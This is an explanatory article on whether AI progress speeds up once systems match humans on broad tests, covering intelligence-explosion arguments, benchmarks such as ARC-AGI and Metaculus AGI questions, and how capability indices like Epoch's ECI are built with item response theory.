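# Does AI progress accelerate once systems match humans on general tests?

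## The claim, and the words needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems. Some forecasters claim that once AI systems reach about human level on broad tests, AI progress will speed up and keep speeding up, because the systems will help build their successors. Writers call the result an intelligence explosion and the process behind it recursive self-improvement (RSI). The idea dates from the 1960s, but direct evidence is much newer. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the models of the AI company Anthropic had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

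The claim has four links:

1. AI systems reach a stated level on broad tests.
2. Systems at that level can do AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of building and improving AI systems.
3. Their research makes AI progress faster.
4. The faster progress delivers better AI researchers sooner, so the pace rises again, and again after that.

Each link needs its own evidence, because any of them could hold while the next one fails. A system may pass exams in law, physics and programming and still be unable to choose a worthwhile experiment. It may do good research and still barely speed up progress, if the laboratory was short of computer chips rather than ideas. Progress may also get faster once and then stay at the new rate, which would matter a great deal but would not be an intelligence explosion.

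### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the argument in print more than once. Good (1962) began with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, engineers could then build one that matched a baby, and for a little more, "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected science to develop explosively at that stage.

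The better-known version appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966), which later writers often date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. This version starts with a machine well above human level, while the 1962 version started near it. Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

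The forecast's failure doesn't refute the argument, but the argument has a gap. A machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better. If the first successor gains one unit of ability, the next half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on, the improvements continue forever but never add up to more than two units.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this gap the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra ability an AI gains when it uses the ability it has to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The key number was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. While k was below one, each pull on the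 control rod raised the neutron count, which then levelled off. The last pull took k to 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. Fermi understood the physics, so he knew beforehand which pull would start this sustained growth. Someone with only the instrument readings would have seen a rise much like the earlier ones and had to wait to see whether it levelled off. Yudkowsky used the reactor as a simple starting example and said he was not arguing by analogy.

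Applied to AI, k gives three cases. If k is below one, the result is a "fizzle". Many computing problems demand exponentially more work for each further step of performance, so returns are logarithmic. If 1,000 units of work buy 3 units of improvement, adding those 3 back as extra work raises the total to only about 3.001. If k is slightly above one, the result is "combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades as clever people reinvested their discoveries, and on this view AI joins that process gradually, since no single system matters much beside billions of people. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this position to the economist Robin Hanson. If k is far above one, the result is an "explosion". The argument for this case is that evolution did not need ever longer stretches of time to produce better hominid brains, and that humans could never use their inventions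 to give themselves faster neurons or larger brains, whereas an AI could make equivalent improvements to itself. Yudkowsky calls the evolutionary comparison incredibly oversimplified in a footnote, and he leaves the size of k open. He asks each camp to write down its return curve formally, so that historical evidence can rule some of them out.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the loop a starting point in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the relevant chapter, sets out the model:

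rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which most of that effort comes from the system itself. If outside effort and recalcitrance are both constant, intelligence grows linearly. After crossover, the effort grows with the system's own intelligence, so growth is exponential if recalcitrance stays constant and faster if it falls. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, it offsets the added effort and growth is linear again. Bostrom thought that recalcitrance would probably fall and that going from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though it could take longer.

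*Superintelligence 6* expresses doubt about the claim, mainly about how near we are to crossover, the point at which a system supplies a large share of the inputs to its own improvement. In its example, Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 percent of their hours searching. They save 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is real but tiny, and it becomes large only at crossover. Crossover need not coincide with human-level test scores, so a forecast that ties acceleration to those scores has to explain why the two should happen at the same time.

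### Benchmarks, frontiers and doubling times

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It stays useful only for a short time. Suppose the best models score 40, then 80, then 98 on a test marked out of 100. The next model can add two points at most, however much better it is. The test is now saturated, meaning the top scores are so high that it no longer separates models. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores cannot be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this leaves no way to draw a long trend line.

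Researchers have two main ways round this. One is a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model; the research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The other is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which an AI agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. Neither removes the ceiling for good. By July 2026 the best models had effectively reached the top of METR's set of tasks, said the podcast host Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

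Most trend lines follow the frontier, meaning the best score any model has reached by a given date. A new model enters the record only if it beats all earlier ones, so cheap or small models do not lower the line. The conclusion can depend heavily on whether the record includes models that a company has built but not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi argues that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that adding its internal models rules out this explanation.

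Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. If it doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*d*. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's data, converts two estimates this way. A doubling every seven months multiplies the time horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and a doubling every three and a half months multiplies it by about ten. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so "twice as fast" can mean that the yearly factor much more than doubles.

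Charts of such growth usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight hours to sixteen. Growth with a constant doubling time, which curves upward on an ordinary chart, becomes a straight line. People who ask whether AI progress has accelerated generally mean whether the doubling time has shortened, which would bend that line upward, and they don't count steady exponential growth as acceleration.

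### Three shapes of growth

A bend can come about in several ways. In a one-time jump, the level rises and progress then returns to its old rate. In a steeper trend, the rate rises once and then stays constant. In self-accelerating growth, the only one of these that matches the full claim, the rate keeps rising because each gain speeds up the next.

The table shows invented scores on an imaginary capability index. Up to year 3, the frontier gains 10 points a year in every column. After that, the first column gets a one-time bonus of 10 points, the second gains 16 points every year, and the third gains 13, 17, 22, 29 and 37 points, with each gain about 30 percent larger than the one before.

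| Year | One-time jump | Steeper trend | Self-accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 4 | 140 | 136 | 133 |
| 5 | 150 | 152 | 150 |
| 6 | 160 | 168 | 172 |
| 7 | 170 | 184 | 201 |
| 8 | 180 | 200 | 238 |

In year 5, two years after the change, the scores are 150, 152 and 150. The pace multiplier, which is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period, is 1.5, 1.6 and 1.5 over those two years. A headline saying that progress is about one and a half times as fast as it was would be true of all three columns. In year 4 the self-accelerating column is the lowest. By year 6 the gap between the highest and lowest columns is 12 points, hardly more than a year of progress at the old rate, and real scores contain errors and rise unevenly as companies finish new models. The difference becomes unmistakable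 only in years 7 and 8.

Real data can also mix the shapes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability. Progress had sped up on three of the four. The best fit across those three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply, combining a jump with a steeper trend. Several curves that keep bending upward fitted nearly as well.

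### Three readings of the record

By December 2026 few people in this debate doubted that some measures had sped up. They disagreed about what kind of speedup it was.

On one reading, a feedback loop has started and is growing. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how a company hands coding and experiments to its AI, the next model arrives sooner and does more of the work, and the one after that arrives sooner still. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came round to this view in the autumn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects automated research to make AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 percent. Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo in November with Patel hosting, puts it at around 20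 percent, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

Others see a one-time jump or a faster trend that has since held steady. Wiblin favored the one-time jump in July 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic. Anthropic's Mythos model had produced roughly six months of progress in three, after which the pace seemed to fall back, and Wiblin thought the model's unusual size might explain the jump. Epoch AI's pair of straight lines is the clearest example of a faster but steady trend. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI's own research in November found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, which encouraged people who expect AI to transform a great deal without runaway progress.

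The remaining reading is that the speedup is mainly in checkable tasks, whose results a computer can mark right or wrong. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Epoch AI similarly cautioned that the three measures it found had sped up lean heavily on programming and mathematics. Wiblin counted the gap between clean and messy work among the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI, and knew of no test that could show whether it was widening or closing.

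## What counts as human-like performance on a general test

Checking whether AI progress speeds up after AI reaches human level requires knowing when it reached that level. The dates differ by years across the best-known general tests, and on some of them AI has not yet reached human level. Much of the difference comes from which people's scores set the human standard and the conditions under which those people took the test.

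### The Turing test and the Metaculus conditions

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. The machine passes if the judge does no better than guessing. Jones and Bergen reported a pass in May 2024 in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) and another ten months later in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). A pass means little without knowing the conditions, since a long talk with a suspicious expert is much harder to pass than a short chat with a stranger. A machine can also fail by doing something too well for a human, such as instantly multiplying two ten-digit numbers.

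The forecasting website Metaculus combined a Turing test with three other conditions to define "weakly general" AI. In the original wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system must be able to do all of the following:

1. Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots.
2. Score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the reader works out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
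3. Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams.
4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus meant these tasks to be easy for a typical college-educated person. By February 2026 only the Atari game was left, according to a tally by the business professor Ethan Mollick cited in Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). Mollick credited the Winograd condition to GPT-3, the SAT to GPT-4 and the Turing test to GPT-4.5, all OpenAI models. Metaculus requires a single system to meet every condition, though later models could presumably manage all three. The limit on SAT exams is a bigger problem, because it is hard to show that a model trained on much of the internet has seen fewer than ten of them.

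Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was still open in mid-2026, with a median forecast of September 3, 2027. In December 2024 the median had been October 14, 2026, and by July 2025 it was May 2, 2027. The expected date moved back almost eleven months while AI improved a great deal, probably because there is little reason to train a leading model on a 1980s video game. This makes the question a poor marker for the start of an intelligence explosion.

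Metaculus also has a stricter question, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces. Its Turing test lasts two hours, allows images and audio, and uses judges who try to expose the machine. Its conditions need only be achievable by "at least some humans", whereas the weaker question's standard is a typical college-educated person. The median forecast was November 8, 2030, more than three years later than for the weaker question.

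### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests around puzzles the solver has never seen, so that memorized answers help little. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few examples of a colored grid changing according to a hidden rule, then applies the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal.

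ARC-AGI-3 rewards economy as well as success. According to The Decoder, the score for each level depends on the square of a ratio:

level score = (moves in the human baseline / moves the AI made)²

An AI that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25 percent for that level. To set the baseline, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, recruited about 500 members of the public without selecting for skill at puzzles. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize explains that it paid them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished. The bonus didn't depend on how many moves a player used, so players had no financial reason to use fewer, which may make the AI look somewhat better by comparison.

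Every leading model scored below 1 percent when the test launched. GPT-5.5 got 0.43 percent, and about three months later its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 7.8 percent, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has two official scores from September, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, obtained with different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

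There is a good argument for counting the higher result, because human players remembered what they had been thinking from one move to the next. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rules out software built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize still expects a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) to solve the games in the standard harness. With the more generous harness, Astra beat the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and used about half as many moves on average.

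ARC Prize called this a major milestone but did not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals that much of the real world lacks. There are also signs that companies can train for this style of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far more on ARC-AGI-3 than on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 also did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

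### A score based on human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. It scores an AI on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. Graders give the AI tasks adapted from human tests and judge the answers themselves, since there is no fixed automatic exam.

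In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Out of 10 points for each ability, GPT-5 got 10 for mathematics, 10 for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning about new problems and 6 for hearing. It got 4 each for working memory, vision and retrieving what it knows, 3 for speed and 0 for storing new long-term memories. In August 2026 the paper's website still listed only these two models, so the scores do not show when AI matches humans on this test. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected a later model, GPT-5.4, to do better with suitable software around it, but doubted that it would reach 100 percent on every ability.

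The "well-educated adult" standard is more demanding than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues say a full score means mastery of everything tested, which a college degree does not guarantee. They also warn against relying on the total score, because a system could score 90 percent with no long-term memory and would be badly handicapped in any task that takes weeks.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that evidence for the theory in humans cannot show that an adapted task measures the same thing in an AI. For example, repeating a list of digits shows how much a person can hold in mind, but a language model that still has the list in its input may only need to copy it. Whether AI scores on different tests rise and fall together, as human scores do, is a separate empirical question.

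### How the baseline changes the date

The ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard puts human performance at 100 percent, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues from the benchmark's technical paper that the figure should be about 53 percent. Both figures can describe the same group of people if each person solves about half the puzzles and every puzzle is solved by at least one of them.

The winning score in the annual ARC Prize contest rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). If it rose evenly over those twelve months, by about 5.6 points a month, it would have passed 53 percent after five months, in the spring of 2026, and the contest's own target of 85 percent after eleven. At the same rate, it would reach 100 percent in early 2027. The date of matching humans on this test therefore varies by more than eight months, depending on which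 of these scores counts as human-like. Commercial models, which passed 90 percent by July, would have different dates.

The shift is larger on ARC-AGI-1. AI reached 85 percent on December 20, 2024, the date on which Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) resolved. But the leaderboard's human score is 98 percent, set by one person who attempted all 100 private puzzles. Nineteen months later, Opus 5 matched the best AI score to date with 97.5 percent, half a point below the human score.

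ARC Prize changed the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 from the second-best player on each level to the median player among those who finished, as its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. If the second-best player solved a level in 20 moves, the median player in 30 and an AI in 40, the AI would score 25 percent under the old rule and 56 percent under the new one. In practice, ARC Prize found that its changes raised scores only marginally.

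The number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed also matter. Tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs for image recognition, commonly allow five guesses per picture and count the answer as right if any guess is correct. A reader replying to Todd observed that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable still with mathematical software.

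Todd thinks randomly chosen people are the wrong comparison for most purposes, since employers hire specialists. Google DeepMind's scheme for grading AGI compares AI with skilled adults instead. An AI is "competent" if it matches the median skilled adult over a wide range of mental tasks and "expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile. The relevant comparison for AI research is narrower still, because very few people do that work at a leading laboratory.

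### Is human level special?

The argument for a change at human level is that AI would start to substitute for workers. A system that can do only part of a job makes the person doing the rest more productive. Todd argues that once a system can do nearly everything a person can, it acts more like an additional worker, and companies can add such workers by running more copies. Some of these copies could do AI research. Forecasters on Metaculus seem to expect something similar. Their median estimate in mid-2026 was 28 months from weakly general AI to superintelligence, although the middle half of their forecast ranged from about 8 months to almost 10 years.

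In older fields, however, human level was a wide range that programs took a long time to cross. The research group AI Impacts found that chess programs needed around 50 years to go from beginner to superhuman. Go programs needed more than 30, according to the group's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). AI Impacts (2020) also found that draughts programs took over 30 years, and that StarCraft programs took about 20 years just to reach a high professional standard.

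Image recognition programs crossed the human range much faster. They took over 14 years to match an untrained person on ImageNet and only three more to match a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). They kept improving over the five years to 2020, and Go programs kept improving for at least three years after passing the best players, so people were evidently not close to the limit in either task. But these figures give only the time between milestones, so they can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down at the top of the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* also notes that developers sometimes tested their programs only against experts, so for some tasks nobody recorded when programs passed the average person.

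The slow progress of game programs through the human range is evidence against the idea that reaching average human ability makes the rest of the range easy. It is much weaker evidence about a feedback loop, because better chess does not help anyone write a better chess program. A grandmaster-level program in the 1990s could not design its successor, suggest a new search method or build a faster chip. People did that work, and they did it no faster once the program could beat them. Programs that learn by playing against themselves are a partial exception, since a stronger player produces better games to learn from, but that process starts well below human level and does not change when the program passes a champion. The claim about AI research might therefore still be true even if progress in games showed no acceleration.

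Forecasting world events is a newer case, and closer to ordinary professional judgment. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had drawn level with "superforecasters", the most accurate human forecasters, and on September 5 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Human level might be special here for a different reason, which is that the best people may already be near the limit of what anyone can predict. If so, AI will level off just above them. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best humans. A plateau in forecasting would come from a limit of the task, and AI research might have no such limit near human level.

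### Checking the crossing dates

A simple way to check the claim is to list the dates when AI passed a human standard on several broad tests, then see whether progress changed pace afterwards. For the Winograd and SAT rows below, the date is the year OpenAI released the model that Mollick credited.

| Test | Human standard | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 90 percent | 2020 |
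| SAT mathematics | 75th percentile of students | 2023 |
| Turing test | Judges cannot tell | May 2024 or March 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 85 percent | December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 53 percent | By spring 2026 |
| Forecasting | Superforecasters | July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Median player | September 2026 |

With this many dates in under seven years, almost any speedup will follow one of them fairly closely, so someone who picks the test after seeing the trend can find a match. The check is informative only if the forecaster names the test, the human standard and the measure of progress in advance. The measure of progress also has to be a different test from the one used for the human comparison. AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1 percent to almost 100 percent in about six months, so that test can no longer measure much further progress.

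Even a good match in timing would not establish the cause. The reported changes of pace begin in 2024 or later, around the time when AI passed ARC-AGI-1. Ordinary language models had done badly on that test for years, and the breakthrough came with reasoning models. Reasoning models could have produced both the test result and the faster trend without any AI doing research. Causation may also run in the opposite direction, because faster progress makes AI match humans on tests sooner and at shorter intervals.

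The order of events can rule out some explanations. METR dates the start of the speedup in Anthropic's models to October 2025, so public models matching superforecasters or ARC-AGI-3 players in the summer and autumn of 2026 cannot have caused it. However, a company's unreleased models may have met those standards earlier, and its researchers would be using those models. If AI passes a test chosen in advance and a separate measure of progress keeps its old pace for several years, that is fairly strong evidence that the test does not mark the point where progress accelerates.

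### The ability that the feedback loop needs

For AI to speed up its own development, it has to be good at AI R&D. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as separate from AGI. They use the term "Recursive AI" for a system that can do all of AI R&D on its own and produce markedly better systems, and say it could arrive before or after AGI. A system's score on their AGI test may not match its research ability. Hearing and speed make up a fifth of the total, so a system could lose most of those points and might still be an excellent AI researcher. A system might also score 90 percent but be a poor researcher because it could not remember last week's experiments.

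A high general score is still some evidence of research ability, since research draws on reasoning, knowledge, memory and planning, but a system could be worse or better at research than its score suggests. Using a general score also implies that AI becomes able to do research all at once, whereas it can take over research piece by piece. Todd lists stages defined by AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*. They include an "automated coder" that replaces an AI project's entire software engineering staff and a "superhuman AI researcher" that automates all of its R&D. Todd gives about a 25 percent chance that AI can automate AI R&D before 2029, and thinks this could happen before AI can do most other jobs.

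Todd also offers a more practical threshold, under which AI has automated AI R&D once a project would slow down more if it lost its AI than if it lost all its human researchers. This does not require AI to match people at everything, and none of the four general tests measures it. ARC Prize is now looking at how its next benchmarks might evaluate recursive self-improvement directly.

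## Building a capability index and reading its scale

A test can fail to separate two models because it is too hard or too easy for both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. GPT-2 was much better than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a larger 2019 version of the Winograd pronoun test. Neither test could show the trend from the original GPT to o3.

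After models saturated MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, researchers wrote Humanity's Last Exam. The best model scored 13.4 percent when the new exam was released in early 2025, according to Understanding AI. We can estimate how much harder the new exam is by comparing the scores of models that have taken both. A capability index uses such comparisons to put dozens of tests on one scale.

### Item response theory

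Schools have the same problem when students sit different exams. Item response theory (IRT), which researchers developed for educational testing, places people and questions on one scale. The chance of a correct answer is

chance = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. With a slope of 1, that chance rises to 73 percent when the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88 percent at two units and 95 percent at three. It falls to 27, 12 and 5 percent at one, two and three units below.

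Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, the same estimated difficulty but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model needs about 13 more points of ability to go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. Because of its steeper slope, ARC-AGI better distinguishes two models of nearly equal ability, but only if both are close to its difficulty. WeirdML is less precise but stays useful over a wider range.

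Suppose that three models have taken two tests, and that only model B has taken both:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | not taken | 73% |

If both tests have a slope of 1, the calculation goes like this:

1. Set the difficulty of the easy test at 0.
2. Model A scored 50 percent on it, so A's ability is 0. Model B scored 88 percent, so B's ability is 2.
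3. Model B scored 12 percent on the hard test, which puts B two units below its difficulty. The hard test's difficulty is therefore 4.
4. Model C scored 73 percent on the hard test, one unit above its difficulty, so C's ability is 5.

C is five units above A, although they have no test in common. The formula also estimates the scores missing from the table. A would score about 2 percent on the hard test, and C about 99 percent on the easy one.

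The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B, the only model that took both tests. If B had scored 27 percent on the hard test, the test's difficulty would be 3 and C's ability would be 4, without anyone retesting C. The estimates also depend on the hard test's slope. If the slope is 2, the original scores give a difficulty of 3 for the test and an ability of 3.5 for C. One model's results on both tests aren't enough to determine the slope, so a real index needs many overlapping results.

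Setting the easy test at 0 was arbitrary. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would multiplying every ability and difficulty by ten and dividing the slopes by ten. Whoever builds an index has to choose the starting point and the size of a unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit did for temperature.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI applies this formula to whole benchmarks, treating each one as a single large question and the model's average score as its result on that question. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A program then adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores matched the real ones as closely as possible. The program did not use release dates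 or computing power, so the upward trend in the results was not built in. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fit accounted for 71 percent of the variation on average.

Averages are much easier to collect than answers to individual questions, but they make the result depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, it would count twice.

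On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes each original unit worth about 24 points and would put GPT-4 at about 125. On both scales, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 is five times as large as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, because the conversion preserves the relative size of gaps. Ratios of scores are not meaningful, so scores of 150 and 130 do not make GPT-5 15 percent better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The index has no maximum. The highest score among the 240 models ranked on Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5* page is 173.

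Epoch AI has since changed its fitting method to estimate a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope. It now publishes each model's average with a range that has a 90 percent probability of containing the true value. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to qualify, since results near the floor or ceiling are weak evidence of its ability. The two anchor models have no error range because Epoch AI fixed their scores by definition. Every other range describes a model's position relative to them.

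Old scores can change when new results arrive, for the same reason that C's ability changed with B's score. If the latest models do unexpectedly well on a benchmark, the fit may lower that benchmark's estimated difficulty, which makes every earlier model that took it look slightly less able. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a score may shift even if the model's own data have not changed, and the anchors may change too. Anyone measuring a trend should take all the scores from a single fit, because copying each score from the report released with the model would mix slightly different scales.

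According to the FAQ, a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. In practice, many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although Ho and colleagues found that the later step was nearly twice as large (about 1.0 units against 0.6). They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the total gain harder to notice. They also say their estimates for the oldest models are less reliable because few results exist for them.

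### Anthropic's version

Anthropic introduced the AECI in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report published with the model on its abilities and risks. According to the card, the index used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. It counts a model with and without written-out reasoning as two models. Few models and tests connect the internal results to the public ones, so there are few models like B in the example above. Anthropic therefore warns that AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable, even though both scales put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

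Anthropic calculates its error ranges by repeating the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. In July 2026 this gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 162.1, with a 95 percent range of 158.0 to 167.3, and Claude Mythos 5 a score of 161.3, with a range of 157.3 to 165.4. Anthropic called the two statistically indistinguishable. It later reported a score of 161.98 for Claude Mythos 5.1, with a range of 158.20 to 169.00, so the three models cannot be ranked using the index.

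The ranges are wide partly because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview and its successors. A comment on *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the standard IRT tool for this problem, a curve showing how precisely a question measures ability at each level. For the formula above, the information from one question is a²p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. A question gives about five times as much information when a model has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly as when the chance is 95 percent. Ability is therefore hardest to measure in the newest models, whose scores matter most for detecting acceleration.

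Repeating the fit with fewer benchmarks shows how much a score depends on individual tests. It cannot show the effect of a whole collection skewed toward one kind of work, and Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says the AECI measures easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement.

If the two indices disagree about a model, the most likely reason is also the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability from a chosen group of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that, on this measure, Claude models do better at software engineering than their general score suggests and worse at mathematics, although the mathematics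 gap may be narrowing. Anthropic's chart names only a handful of its benchmarks. If the full collection contains more programming and less mathematics than Epoch AI's, the same Claude models will look better on the AECI.

A company might also train its models, deliberately or not, to do well on the tests it runs every week. Ho and colleagues looked for this in the public data by comparing benchmarks that AI companies report with benchmarks they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, or about 3 points on today's scale, but the difference could be due to chance. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat that check on its internal benchmarks.

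The AECI can also cover models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR's November assessment used three such models, which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi notes that including recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. The public ECI cannot show this progress until the models are released.

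### Does capability have a unit?

The claim that AI progress has sped up compares the size of recent gains with the size of earlier ones. This comparison needs a scale with equal units, like Celsius, where going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay by a contractor for the research group Forethought, argues that no measure of AI capability has such units. Scores may show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

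The ECI's units come from its S-shaped curve. Choosing the logistic function means treating rises from 50 to 73 percent, from 73 to 88 percent and from 88 to 95 percent as roughly equal gains in ability on every benchmark. Nothing in the scores requires this choice. Ho and colleagues also tried straight lines cut off at 0 and 100 percent, which fitted the data about as well. With straight lines, the first gain is more than three times as large as the last.

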